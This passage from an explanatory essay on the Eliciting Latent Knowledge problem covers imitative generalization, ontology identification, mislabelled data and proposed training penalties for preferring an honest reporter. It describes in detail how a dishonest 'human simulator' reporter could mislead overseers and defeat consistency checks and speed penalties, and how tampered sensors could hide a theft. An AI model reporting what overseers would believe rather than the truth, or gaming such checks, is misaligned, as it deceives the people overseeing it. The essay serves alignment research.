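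$$z^* = \arg\max_z \left[ \log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z) \right].$$

$P_H(z)$ is how plausible a human finds the change, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability a human who accepted the change would assign to what actually happened. Nobody could evaluate every candidate by hand, so a model learns to imitate these human judgments. Humans then use $z^*$ to answer new questions.

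The plausibility term is meant to prevent bad generalisation. If all the labelled photographs of huskies show them on snow, the rule "white ground means husky" fits the photographs as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf". But people find the second rule far more plausible, so the search selects it over the first.

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed with Filan (2021) how imitative generalization could augment debate. In one version, the debaters would propose whole models of the world, and the trainers would test these against the data. Christiano and colleagues point out that this would be an unusual debate, because a single move could be about as large as the debater.

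In the SmartVault, a human with AI assistants would adopt the best change that a search could find using roughly the resources needed to train the unaligned AI, then operate the vault and label the results. If the search works, the human can use knowledge that would have taken too many resources to reach by science, and the new labels will show that the previous reporter was bad.

Ideally, $z^*$ would add something to the human's model, such as better knowledge of transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But in the worst case, the model that predicts best has no variable for a diamond. Humans could use it to forecast the footage extremely well, but it wouldn't be clear how to use it to label anything else. The search might also keep a variable called "diamond" but change its meaning, which could be even worse if nobody noticed.

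People might still be able to work out what the new model is about. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, a computer to run it on, and a program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code, people could perhaps find themselves in the simulation within a few years. The right match might be obvious once they found it.

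This is a reason to think a solution exists, but it doesn't provide one. A worst-case strategy needs a procedure for recognising the right match for *any* model the search might return. The humans are back where they started, with a model that makes excellent predictions but no reliable way to get answers from it about diamonds. If they train a reporter on the questions they can answer, they may get a human simulator again.

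### Ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the AI reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's. The main challenge is finding that correspondence.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives one precise example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. In the example, the grid is the whole of physical reality, and the predictor reasons about individual cells. Humans see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain what they see in terms of objects. One such object, a "D", has size 5 and moves diagonally. At the level of cells, it is a particular moving pattern.

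Suppose someone asks whether there is a D at location $\ell$ at time $t$. Let $h$ be a possible history of the grid, $P(h)$ the probability that the predictor gives it after taking the observations into account, and $o(h)$ the counts that humans would see in that history. The two reporters answer with different probabilities:

$$\text{Direct translator:} \quad \sum_h P(h)\,\mathbf{1}[\,h \text{ contains the D pattern at } \ell, t\,]$$

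$$\text{Human simulator:} \quad \sum_h P(h)\,P_H(\text{D at } \ell, t \mid o(h))$$

The direct translator checks the cells for the pattern, while the human simulator reports what people would infer from the counts. If some other arrangement of cells produced the same counts, the human simulator would still report a D. The direct translator needs a list of which pattern of cells each human word refers to, but the humans in this world have never seen a cell and couldn't provide that list.

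The right translation is easy to state here because the example stipulates both models. Christiano and colleagues can't say in general what the right translation is, or even why one should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human's both predict well because each corresponds to reality, so a translation should go from one model to reality and from there to the other model.

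Mismatches could take several forms. In the standard example, the difference is in physics. Humans might model the world as solid objects while the AI models it as atoms, or humans might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. The example is useful, but Christiano and colleagues don't think it's very likely. They also expect it to be one of the easier cases, since science might compete well with gradient descent in physics.

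The AI's concepts could also be *higher*-level than human ones. It might make long-term predictions using alien principles about memes and sociology that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or desires.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, where the AI's way of thinking doesn't divide into concepts a person would recognise. Their best illustration is the large language model. By 2021, researchers who looked inside these models could recognise only some of the computation. Christiano and colleagues allow that the models may think mostly in human concepts that nobody has found yet, but they don't think anyone knows enough to be confident of this.

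Even a full solution to ontology identification might not solve ELK. A predictor could, for instance, train a smaller model to simulate some part of the world quickly. This inner model might contain knowledge that the reporter can't translate without solving a second ELK problem. Christiano and colleagues call cases like this learned optimization, because the trained model runs an optimization process. They have some rough ideas for handling it but little sense of how hard it will be, so they are very uncertain whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They work on ontology identification first because it looks like the base case. It's hard to say how an inner model's knowledge should reach the reporter before anyone knows how to translate a simple model.

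### Could some other dataset work?

Three failures don't show that a fourth dataset would also fail. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general argument. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show what affects what and special nodes stand for the AI's decisions and its training score. Some variables are latent for the developers, meaning that the developers can't observe them directly, so the training score can't depend directly on them.

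One example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The reports don't include sunshine. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to guess it well, but the developers can't check the guess against the actual sunshine.

Friedl and colleagues then consider "robustly capable" agents, which would get the best achievable training score under any change to the environment. A training strategy that doesn't distinguish between these agents may produce one that simulates the evaluation process rather than one that is honest. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is *certain* to produce an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct.

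This is consistent with the first two rounds and suggests that their counterexamples don't come only from poorly chosen data. But the theorem only rules out a guarantee of an honest reporter, so a good dataset might still make one very likely. It also doesn't rule out strategies that use information about how the agent computes its answers.

Better data could be very valuable in practice. If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would use labellers who make different kinds of mistakes, along with some extremely careful labels. They would push debate and amplification as far as possible and combine them with deliberately tricky scenes, which they think might have a good chance of catching many bad reporters. They would also like to keep some of the reporters' training data from the predictor, so that it can't reliably infer what the evaluators can detect.

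### When the labels are wrong

Everything so far assumes that the labels are correct. A systematic error, such as always mistaking a certain kind of fake for a diamond, is worse than missing data because the human simulator can predict and copy it. Random errors matter less because neither reporter can predict them.

Even a few mistakes in the training data could be enough to keep training from producing an honest reporter. If training the honest reporter took 10,000 examples, the error rate would have to be well below 1 in 10,000. If it took a billion examples and none could be wrong, the error rate would have to be around $10^{-9}$. Christiano and colleagues suggest several remedies.

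The simplest change is to stop asking the reporter to match human answers exactly, since a human simulator can also gain an advantage by copying humans' arbitrary choices of wording. The trainers would instead generate an alternative answer $A'$ for each answer $A$, and give $A$ a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than $A'$ and 0 otherwise. An honest answer should rarely lose such a comparison. This works badly for probabilities, because if the diamond turns out to be safe, "10% likely to be safe" isn't unambiguously wrong. The trainers can avoid this problem by having the predictor generate many specific scenarios and asking the reporter a yes-or-no question about each.

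Another remedy is to train an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be mistaken. The critic can leave people unsure about many scenes, as long as they remain confident about enough others. A sophisticated enough critic could perhaps make people doubt anything. Christiano and colleagues would rely on something like debate or amplification to prevent this, so the remedy also has the problems of those techniques.

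The trainers could also look for the few training examples that teach the reporter to answer wrongly. They would take some confusing situations where the two reporters would probably disagree, and estimate which examples most influence the reporter's answers there. If a few labels largely determine those answers, the trainers can check those labels more carefully or throw them out. They can do this without knowing the right answers in the confusing situations.

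Finally, if the reporter can learn from fewer examples, there are fewer chances for error. But a shortcut that speeds up learning might also favour the human simulator, for example by letting the reporter reuse the predictor's knowledge of how people think. The honest reporter may also need a lot of data anyway in the hardest cases, where the translation is complicated.

Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside partly because they find these remedies promising. Perfect labels wouldn't make the baseline work, so the training procedure probably has to change anyway, and until it does, nobody knows exactly what data it will need. A procedure that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate some small number of mistakes. It is very hard to predict how many without having the procedure, so it makes sense to look for one first, though it might tolerate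 fewer mistakes than any realistic set of labels would contain.

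## Can training be made to prefer the honest reporter?

If the direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well, training can favor one over the other only because of how they work, such as their size, their running time or which parts of the predictor they read. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a regularizer, an extra term in the training loss, that penalizes the human simulator more than the direct translator.

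Let $\theta_R$ be the reporter's parameters and $\ell(q,a)$ the loss that people assign to answer $a$ to question $q$, with zero for a good answer. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta_R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(q,a)\big] + \lambda\,R(\theta_R).$$

The first term is the average loss over the training questions, $R$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If both reporters answer every training question well, the first term is zero for both, and training should select whichever has the lower $R$.

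The size of $\lambda$ matters once the labels contain mistakes. If copying those mistakes lowers the human simulator's answer loss by $\varepsilon$, the direct translator has the lower total loss only if $\lambda(R_{\text{simulator}} - R_{\text{translator}}) > \varepsilon$. But if $\lambda$ is too large, the reporter with the lowest total loss might be one that always says "yes", because that reporter is both short and fast.

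### Is the honest reporter simpler?

To imitate a person, a reporter needs that person's whole model of the world. *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* writes the answer of an idealised human who has seen the observations $\omega$ as

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big).$$

Here $P$ gives the human's probability for each way $s$ the world might develop, $O(s)$ is what they would observe in that case, and $\text{Answer}$ turns the resulting beliefs into words. A human simulator must contain all three. The direct translator only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. It doesn't need a model of how diamonds, robbers and cameras affect each other, because the predictor has already computed what happens.

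The direct translator might therefore be the shorter program, in which case a penalty on complexity would favour it. One simple penalty is $R = \lVert\theta_R\rVert^2$, the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. The trainers could also train a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for one precise question. An honest reporter that only locates diamonds needs very few concepts, while a human simulator needs most of the human's model to answer anything well. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because the trainers could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

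This fails if the predictor is large enough. The formula for the human's answer doesn't refer to how the predictor works, so the human simulator stays about the same length as the predictor grows, while the direct translator can keep getting longer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that counts the people in a room. Its task might be fairly easy if the predictor reasons about solid bodies, but its definition of a person gets longer if the predictor reasons about molecules, and longer still with atoms and then fields. At some point the honest definition is longer than the entire model of the human.

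They don't find this example particularly realistic, and the sequence can't continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But the inner workings of existing neural networks already look complicated, so a translation into human concepts, if one exists, could plausibly be very long.

### Bigger patterns in the Game of Life

The Game of Life allows a more precise comparison. The predictor tracks individual cells, while humans see only the number of live cells in large blocks. The humans explain these counts with a short catalogue of objects, including the diagonally moving D and an "E", which has size 13 and moves along a row or column. They call confusing regions "Active". In their model, an Active region has a 2% chance of emitting a D and a 0.1% chance of emitting an E at each step.

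The human simulator's description is mostly this catalogue, while the direct translator's is mostly a dictionary that gives the exact pattern of cells for each object. A dictionary entry specifies every cell, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the object. A catalogue entry gives only a size, a way of moving and an origin, however big the object is.

As a rough illustration, the pattern for a D fits into a 3-by-3 square, so 9 bits are enough to record which cells are alive. A pattern that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 square could need a million bits, but a human can write down a size of up to a million in about 20. With $k$ kinds of object and $n$ cells in each pattern, the lengths would be roughly

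$$\text{Direct translator:}\quad kn \qquad\qquad \text{Human simulator:}\quad c + k\log_2 n,$$

where $c$ covers everything in the human model that doesn't depend on $n$. For small patterns, $c$ may make the human simulator longer. For large enough patterns, the direct translator is always longer, and a complexity penalty selects the wrong reporter.

The logarithm is only an example; Christiano and colleagues claim only that the human side grows more slowly than $n$. A very regular pattern could also be described more briefly than by listing its cells. The penalty still fails in the worst case, because the breaker can choose irregular patterns.

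The same example is a counterexample to penalizing running time. To find a large object, the direct translator has to compare every cell with the pattern. The human simulator works with counts, which Christiano and colleagues assume become coarser as the objects grow. Adding up a block also involves every cell, but the predictor has to produce those counts anyway, so the human simulator can reuse them with little extra computation.

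A precursor of this example, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, came out of a week's work with Christiano in 2021 and illustrates what would go wrong. In its scenario, humans distinguish "still life", which is stable, from "soup", which keeps changing, and build thick walls of still life to protect something important. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own cell counts so that it looks like still life. A reporter that reasons from the counts would answer that the wall is intact.

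The post also argues that the bad reporter may be even simpler than its full description suggests, because the AI already has to learn its own model to make predictions and the human's model to understand the questions. Once it has both, going from one to the other through the observations takes very few extra bits. Christiano and colleagues don't base their counterexamples on this kind of sharing, because a trainer might be able to stop the reporter from using the predictor's knowledge of humans. Even then, the reporter could learn its own model of humans, which might be simpler than the honest translation.

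### Penalising computation time

A direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, while a human simulator has to reason through the human's entire model to answer even one question. So the trainers could let $R$ be the time the reporter takes to answer.

A large predictor is a problem here too. If its Bayes net has $10^{13}$ nodes, the honest reporter may have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question, which takes a lot of computation even if the work on each node is trivial. If the human simulator's running time were fixed as predictors grew, it would eventually be faster than the honest reporter.

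However, the human simulator's running time may not be fixed. The version that remains after the attempts to improve the training data makes the best inferences it can within the human's model, and those inferences may become harder as the predictor improves and the trainers use harder scenes. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's inferences instead of starting from scratch, and this advantage may grow as the predictor improves.

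For this to work, the training scenes must include inference problems that are hard for the human simulator but that the predictor has already solved. This is difficult to arrange. A scene with an encrypted message, for example, gives neither reporter an advantage, because neither the human simulator nor the predictor can decrypt it.

Christiano and colleagues think this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. They can't rule out a clever dataset in which direct translation saves enough time to make the honest reporter the fastest, and they leave the search for one to further research. Even a dishonest fastest reporter would help if it contained the direct translator, since someone might then be able to extract it.

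### Penalising late variables

The predictor computes the predicted footage last. The human simulator needs this footage, whereas the direct translator can use variables from earlier in the computation, such as the one that records where the diamond is. A reporter seems suspicious if it depends on the predicted footage to answer a question about the diamond.

To exploit this difference, the trainers let the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, and charge it for all the computation that went into them. They also charge it for its own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the inputs, for which the predictor has done no work, and redo the whole prediction for free. The penalty is

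$$R = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\,T_{\text{predictor}}(V_q) + T_{\text{reporter}}(q)\,\big],$$

where $V_q$ is the set of variables the reporter reads to answer question $q$, and each $T$ is an amount of computation.

Suppose a predictor simulates a scene in 100 steps of equal cost. At step 40 the thief takes the diamond behind a screen, and at step 90 the screen rips on camera. The direct translator can answer "no" after step 40. The human simulator can't answer until it has found out whether the observer will notice anything, so it has to wait at least until step 90. (The step numbers are invented, but the scene comes from Christiano and colleagues.)

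The breaker looks for a scene in which the order is reversed, so that it becomes clear what the human will believe before it becomes clear what is true. In one such scene, a very competent robber tampers with the camera at step 10 so that it will always show a safe diamond. The robber will steal the diamond at step 40, but only if nobody can detect it. At step 10 it is already settled that the human won't believe a theft happened, although it isn't yet settled whether one will.

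A reporter under pressure to answer early can exploit this. An honest reporter searches for an argument that the diamond will really be in the room and stops when it finds one. A faster reporter stops as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be there or the human will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training scenes without reducing accuracy, training may select it, and the reporter will then declare the diamond safe at step 10.

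This counterexample works even if the human simulator is complex, as long as the predictor's later steps take so much computation that even a small chance of skipping them justifies a long search for shortcuts.

### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the predictor's 38th variable equals its 187th. The same test would give meaningless answers with a predictor that arranges its variables differently. A human simulator only has to locate the footage, so it works with a much wider range of predictors.

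The trainers could therefore penalise a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with, where "works well" means roughly that its answers look plausible to a human given the predictions. They can't count all possible predictors, but they can search for the simplest one that works with the reporter. If the search finds a very simple one, the reporter isn't very specific. Leaving aside the terms that measure whether the answers look plausible, the penalty has the form

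$$R = \big[C(\text{actual predictor}) - C(\text{simplest alternative})\big] + C(\text{reporter}),$$

where $C$ is complexity.

The idea is better justified than it may first appear. If someone already knows the human's model, telling them how that model corresponds to the predictor's also tells them a lot about the predictor. The direct translator's parameters therefore both define the reporter and help describe the predictor, which offsets part of the penalty for a long translation.

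The structure resembles that of an earlier algorithm by Christiano, and *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* identifies many problems with that algorithm and patches some of them. One weakness is that the simplest predictor that works with a reporter may be one that is certain nothing interesting will ever happen. Christiano and colleagues think the trainers would also have to check conditional probabilities, such as how likely the diamond is to stay in place if a robber breaks in, because such a predictor would get them badly wrong.

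A bad reporter can also be built to work with only one predictor. It memorises a description of that predictor and checks a random part of the predictor against it before each answer. If the check fails, it outputs nonsense. Otherwise, it answers like a human simulator. The penalty for flexibility therefore doesn't apply to it, and the spot checks take hardly any time. Its only real disadvantage is that it has to store the description. The invented numbers below show when that disadvantage is large enough to matter.

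| Actual predictor | Reporter | $C$(reporter) | $C$(simplest alternative) | Penalty $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex ($C=1{,}000$) | Human simulator | 20 | 100 | 920 |
| Complex ($C=1{,}000$) | Human simulator that memorises the predictor | 1,020 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Complex ($C=1{,}000$) | Direct translator | 60 | 400 | **660** |
| Simple ($C=10$) | Human simulator | 20 | 5 | **25** |
| Simple ($C=10$) | Human simulator that memorises the predictor | 30 | 10 | 30 |
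| Simple ($C=10$) | Direct translator | 60 | 10 | 60 |

The penalty does what the trainers want when the predictor is complex, but with a simple predictor the discount can never exceed 10, which is too small to make up for the length of the translation.

A predictor can be both simple and hard to translate. The Game of Life is an example, since its rules take only a few lines to write down and apply to every cell of an enormous grid. A predictor that models atoms could be similar. But a realistic predictor also needs probabilities for how the world starts out, and these can't be simple because they would include everything it knows about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this added complexity makes the penalty work, because the human simulator describes that part of the predictor just as well as the direct translator does, but they consider the question unsettled.

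They also suggest shortening the translation as a fix for simple predictors. If a predictor represents the world as quarks, the reporter could define diamond as some arrangement of quarks that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. It could then search for whatever fits instead of listing the arrangements that count as diamond. In the Game of Life, it would search for a pattern that behaves like a D instead of storing the cells. A few facts may be enough to single out the right pattern, whereas a human simulator has to store everything humans believe about it.

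This could make an honest reporter much shorter. But the search must be restricted so that it can't return the human simulator, which also satisfies most of what people expect of a diamond detector. The trainers could use machine learning to look for such a restriction, though nobody knows whether a simple enough one exists.

### Checking answers against each other

The penalties so far depend on how the reporter works internally, but the trainers can also compare its answers across many scenes. For example, two scenes might have nearly the same actions and footage, except that the thief's screen rips in one. A reporter that mentions the screen only when it rips is probably reporting what a human could detect.

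More generally, the trainers could choose some quantity, collect the reporter's answers about it over many inputs, and let $R$ measure how implausible people find the resulting distribution. A human simulator handles each input separately, without making its answers consistent across inputs. To make them consistent, it would have to consider other inputs too, and it couldn't predict which ones if the trainers chose them at random. Answering honestly might then be the easiest way to keep $R$ low.

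Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers who try to convince a much weaker verifier. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but this is much harder for two provers who can't communicate, because their answers have to be consistent and neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. Using two provers greatly enlarges the class of problems for which honesty is their best policy.

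Whether it works for reporters depends on whether a way to cheat exists and whether cheating takes less effort than honesty. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a way to cheat always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. Several stories can usually fit the same evidence, and people choose between them partly by preferring simple ones.

Two examples support this suspicion. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* considers training a translation so that predicting the next state and then translating it gives the same result as translating first and then predicting. A translation that maps every state to an empty grid meets this condition perfectly, since an empty grid stays empty. De Blanc's method for translating between ontologies, which also looks for maps that preserve predictions, has a related problem. If someone has tampered with the sensors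 so that the world looks like state $Y$, then mapping the tampered state to $Y$ reproduces everything the human expects to see.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which covers proposals submitted to a later contest, describes another way to compare scenes. If two worlds have identical footage but only one still has the diamond, only the direct translator's answers differ between them. The trainers could therefore reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or vary more. This separates the two original reporters, but a bad reporter might vary its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

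### A suspicious correlation

The most detailed consistency check uses a statistical pattern that human simulation produces. In one set of scenes, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Now suppose some plans have a harmless-looking property $X$, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. This can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera feed. The predictor models this effect, so it puts the chance of tampering given $X$ at 49%. People can see that a plan has $X$ but don't understand why it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%.

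Let $T$ be tampering, $V$ a successful defence by the vault, and $S$ the diamond looking safe, which happens if either $T$ or $V$ does. Both models treat $T$ and $V$ as independent. Given $X$, they assign these probabilities to a diamond that looks safe:

$$P_H(S \mid X) = 1 - 0.99 \times 0.99 = 1.99\%$$

$$P_{AI}(S \mid X) = 1 - 0.51 \times 0.99 = 49.51\%$$

The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and interprets it as a human would. Its overall probability for tampering is therefore the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe, times the human's probability of tampering if it does:

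$$P_{AI}(S \mid X)\,P_H(T \mid S, X) = 0.4951 \times \frac{0.01}{0.0199} \approx 24.9\%.$$

The calculation for a successful defence is the same. For both together, the numerator is $0.01 \times 0.01$, which gives $0.4951 \times 0.0001/0.0199 \approx 0.25\%$.

| Given $X$ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 24.9% |
| Successful defence | 1% | 24.9% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
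| Both, if they were independent | 0.49% | 6.2% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the human simulator's chance of both. But this is the human's probability of both *if the diamond looks safe*, so it must be multiplied by the 49.5% chance that the diamond looks safe. The argument still holds after this correction, and the contrast with 6.2% becomes somewhat larger.

When the diamond looks safe, the human simulator has to explain this by either tampering or defence, and once one explains it, the other is no longer needed. Because the diamond looks safe far more often than the human model predicts, the simulator's answers about tampering and defence have a strong negative correlation over many scenes. The direct translator's answers show no correlation.

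When the human model treats the two causes as independent, the size of the effect has a simple formula. The human simulator's probability of both, divided by what it would be under independence, is

$$\frac{P_H(S \mid X)}{P_{AI}(S \mid X)} = \frac{1.99}{49.51} \approx \frac{1}{25}.$$

If people and the predictor agreed on how often the diamond looks safe, the ratio would be 1 and the correlation would be zero. If people expected a safe-looking diamond too often, the correlation would be positive. The trainers can use the reporter's answers on many scenes to learn which way the human model errs, and then penalise a correlation in the corresponding direction.

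The direct translator might also report a negative correlation if, for instance, the vault only had the resources to do one of the two things. Christiano and colleagues say the human simulator would still show a stronger negative correlation whenever people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. The check also requires somebody to notice $X$, which might take a lot of work.

### How to pass the check dishonestly

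A bad reporter can start from the human simulator's answers and remove the evidence of simulation. It looks for a property $X$ of a given scene and two events whose reported correlation would reveal a human simulator. It then adjusts its answers about those events to push the correlation in the opposite direction, while keeping them compatible with the predicted footage. It repeats this for enough combinations of properties and events to reduce its penalty by more than the remaining human simulation adds.

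This reporter could even get a better score than the direct translator, because it can overcorrect. Christiano and colleagues think a good check should ideally give its best score to the honest reporter, but this seems hard to arrange when the human model contains systematic errors. They have very little idea whether this difficulty rules out the whole approach.

Cheating also takes time. Most of the extra work involves only the human's model, so it takes little computation compared with running a large predictor. But the reporter also has to determine in which direction the human's model is wrong, and the obvious way to do that is to run the predictor on several more scenes with property $X$. If that were the only way, cheating might be slower than answering honestly.

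The breaker can avoid this by supposing there is a medium-sized model good enough to reveal the human's errors. If the human model has size $N$, the medium one might have size $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$. If the computation per run is proportional to size, a reporter could run the medium model a million times and use 1/500,000 as much computation as one run of the predictor.

Nobody has written out the consistency checks and the cheating strategy in enough detail to confirm that the cheat gets a low loss. Christiano and colleagues call their general argument against consistency checks very far from watertight and think some check may well exist that gives honesty a large speed advantage. The builder has lost this round to a counterexample that is only sketched, so there is more reason to keep working on the speed penalty than on the complexity penalty.

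### The most hopeful combinations

Of the five penalties, Christiano and colleagues are particularly optimistic about the ones on computation time and late variables, combined with consistency checks, because these may force even a bad reporter to work out the direct translation. For example, the reporter that stops at step 10 already searches for an argument that the diamond is really there, and becomes dishonest only because it adds a shortcut.

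If the trainers knew all the shortcuts, they could train a translator that scores well when combined with them, then remove the shortcuts before asking questions that matter. They generally won't know them, but imitative generalization, the proposed search for knowledge that humans can use themselves, might find them. It would search for the translation and shortcuts that most help a human get the best possible score on the regularised training task. The same human would then use this knowledge to give correct answers instead of high-scoring ones. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain the translation.

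They also see significant promise in penalising reporters that fit many predictors, provided the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they think is typical.

If a developer had to act quickly, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as problematic if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that performs well in training but fails later is probably doing something like human simulation, so when reporters disagree, the alarming answer deserves more trust. This argument fails if training rewards any reporter for giving alarming answers or for disagreeing with the others. Christiano and colleagues think methods like these could plausibly work for ontology identification in practice, but would almost certainly fail for large models that run their own learning or planning processes.

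### Reasons for consistency

The idea they were probably most excited about in 2021 is also one of the vaguest. People expect the world to follow certain regularities, for instance that a dropped object usually falls. A predictor and reporter together should reproduce these regularities, and both the direct translator and the human simulator can do so, but for different reasons. The predictor must contain some structure that corresponds to the regularity, and the direct translator exposes that structure. The human simulator is consistent largely because it searches for a story that fits what people expect.

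Christiano and colleagues use "reason" to mean roughly a way to verify that the answers are probably consistent. The crudest way is to run the whole system on many inputs and check whether they are, but there may be much shorter ones. Suppose people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. If one neuron represents the diamond's presence at 10 minutes and is strongly connected to another that represents it at 11, that connection explains most of the regularity without anyone running the rest of the model.

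Training could then look for a reporter *together with* a reason why it is consistent, and base the penalty on the reason. They suggest three ways to do this:

- Prefer simple reasons. For the direct translator, consistency might follow from a few local facts about the predictor. For the human simulator, the explanation first has to establish correlations in the footage and then show how human inference turns them into consistent answers.
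- Prefer reasons that rest on facts about the predictor over reasons that rest on facts about the reporter. This is closest to the original intuition, but it isn't clear how to define it.
- Treat the reason as evidence for a hypothesis $H$, that the human and the predictor are modelling the same reality and the reporter matches the corresponding parts correctly.

On the last approach, the trainers would compare how likely they would be to find such a reason if $H$ were true with how likely they would be to find it for a random reporter:

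$$\frac{P(\text{reason} \mid H)}{P(\text{reason} \mid \text{random reporter})}.$$

If only one reporter in a million matched the concepts correctly, this ratio would have to be well above a million before the trainers could trust the reporter. The human simulator's consistency should be treated as weak evidence, because the simulator searches for consistent stories and will produce them whether or not they are true.

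This would be difficult to cheat. A bad reporter that found a way to look consistent would usually be consistent because it calculates what the trainers check, and looking at the reason for its consistency would reveal this. But the approach needs an account of reasons that works for messy neural networks, and Christiano and colleagues say they have no good answer to what reasons are or exactly how to use them.

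In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still considers preferring the simplest argument for a regularity better than other ways of regularising the reporter, but no longer thinks it always works. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the approach it took up instead, which is to check whether the diamond in each new scene looks safe for the usual reason.

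## What does it mean to say that a model knows something?

Every counterexample in the builder-breaker game depends on the claim that the model knew the right answer when its reporter gave a wrong one. Christiano and colleagues judge that claim case by case, without a formal definition of knowledge.

### Seven signs of knowledge

They do have some informal criteria. Suppose a reporter answers $A$ to a question when a different answer $A'$ is right. The evidence that the model knew better is strong if all of these hold:

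- The question is plainly about something in the real world, such as whether a screen is in front of the camera. Its meaning is just as plain in the relevant training scenes.
- $A$ and $A'$ are very different. If they are estimates, the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty.
- The thing in question has observable effects, and humans roughly understand them.
- The AI understands how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases. It would answer correctly wherever people could check, if that lowered its loss.
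- The thing matters to the AI's task. If it had been different, different outputs would have scored well.
- Some feature of the AI's computation tracks the thing reliably, and the AI gets a lower loss *because* it does.
- In this particular scene, the same feature gives the AI a much lower loss than it would have had if $A$ had been the better answer.

Christiano and colleagues don't claim that knowledge requires all of these criteria, and they don't know how to test whether an arbitrary system has knowledge. They also accept that a case might meet every criterion and still not look like knowledge, and the builder would then have to argue that it isn't.

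The criteria about loss rule out some candidates. If thieves usually come at night, a feature that detects darkness will correlate with theft, but it will miss a theft at noon. A feature that tracks theft perfectly doesn't count either if the predictor never uses it.

The comparison with what would have happened otherwise can be hard to apply. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and hung a screen in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts footage of a safe diamond. Without the screen, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal and the forecast would have been badly wrong, so the predictor meets the criterion for the question "Is something blocking the camera?" But if the diamond had still been there behind the screen, the footage and the loss would have been the same. For the question "Is the diamond there?", the result depends on which alternative one imagines, and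 Christiano and colleagues specify only "some kind of counterfactual". The predictor may still know that the diamond is gone, because it can infer this from the theft, but its knowledge of the tampering is easier to establish.

### What narrow elicitation asks for

Tampering is also closer to what Christiano and colleagues most want to find out. When people look safe in a predicted future, the researchers want to know why. The ordinary explanation is that the people are fine and the sensors recorded them. But the scene might look normal only because someone deliberately made it look that way, by pointing the camera at a moving picture, using actors or lifelike machines, or controlling some of the people's neurons with tiny computers.

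Narrow elicitation is limited to clear questions about things people already understand. It requires the reporter to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the alternatives, but not to explain the alternatives in detail. If an alternative involves technology that nobody understands, the reporter can answer that it happened by chance or that something beyond the questioner's understanding happened.

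The ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one, shows how this works. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects. If someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago, the AI should say "yes" in the ordinary case, even though its own model contains no lasting object. If somebody has swapped the chair for a copy, whether all at once or one tiny piece at a time, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The reporter doesn't have to settle whether the result counts as the "same" chair.

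In another case, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word to describe. The AI doesn't have to teach anyone about germs. If someone had poisoned the guests, the AI shouldn't blame miasma, because the pattern would then be a coincidence. But they wouldn't accept any case about miasma as a counterexample, because the human concept is too poor to support unambiguous answers. Deciding what the AI ought to say would be a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

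### Could narrow answers be enough for safety?

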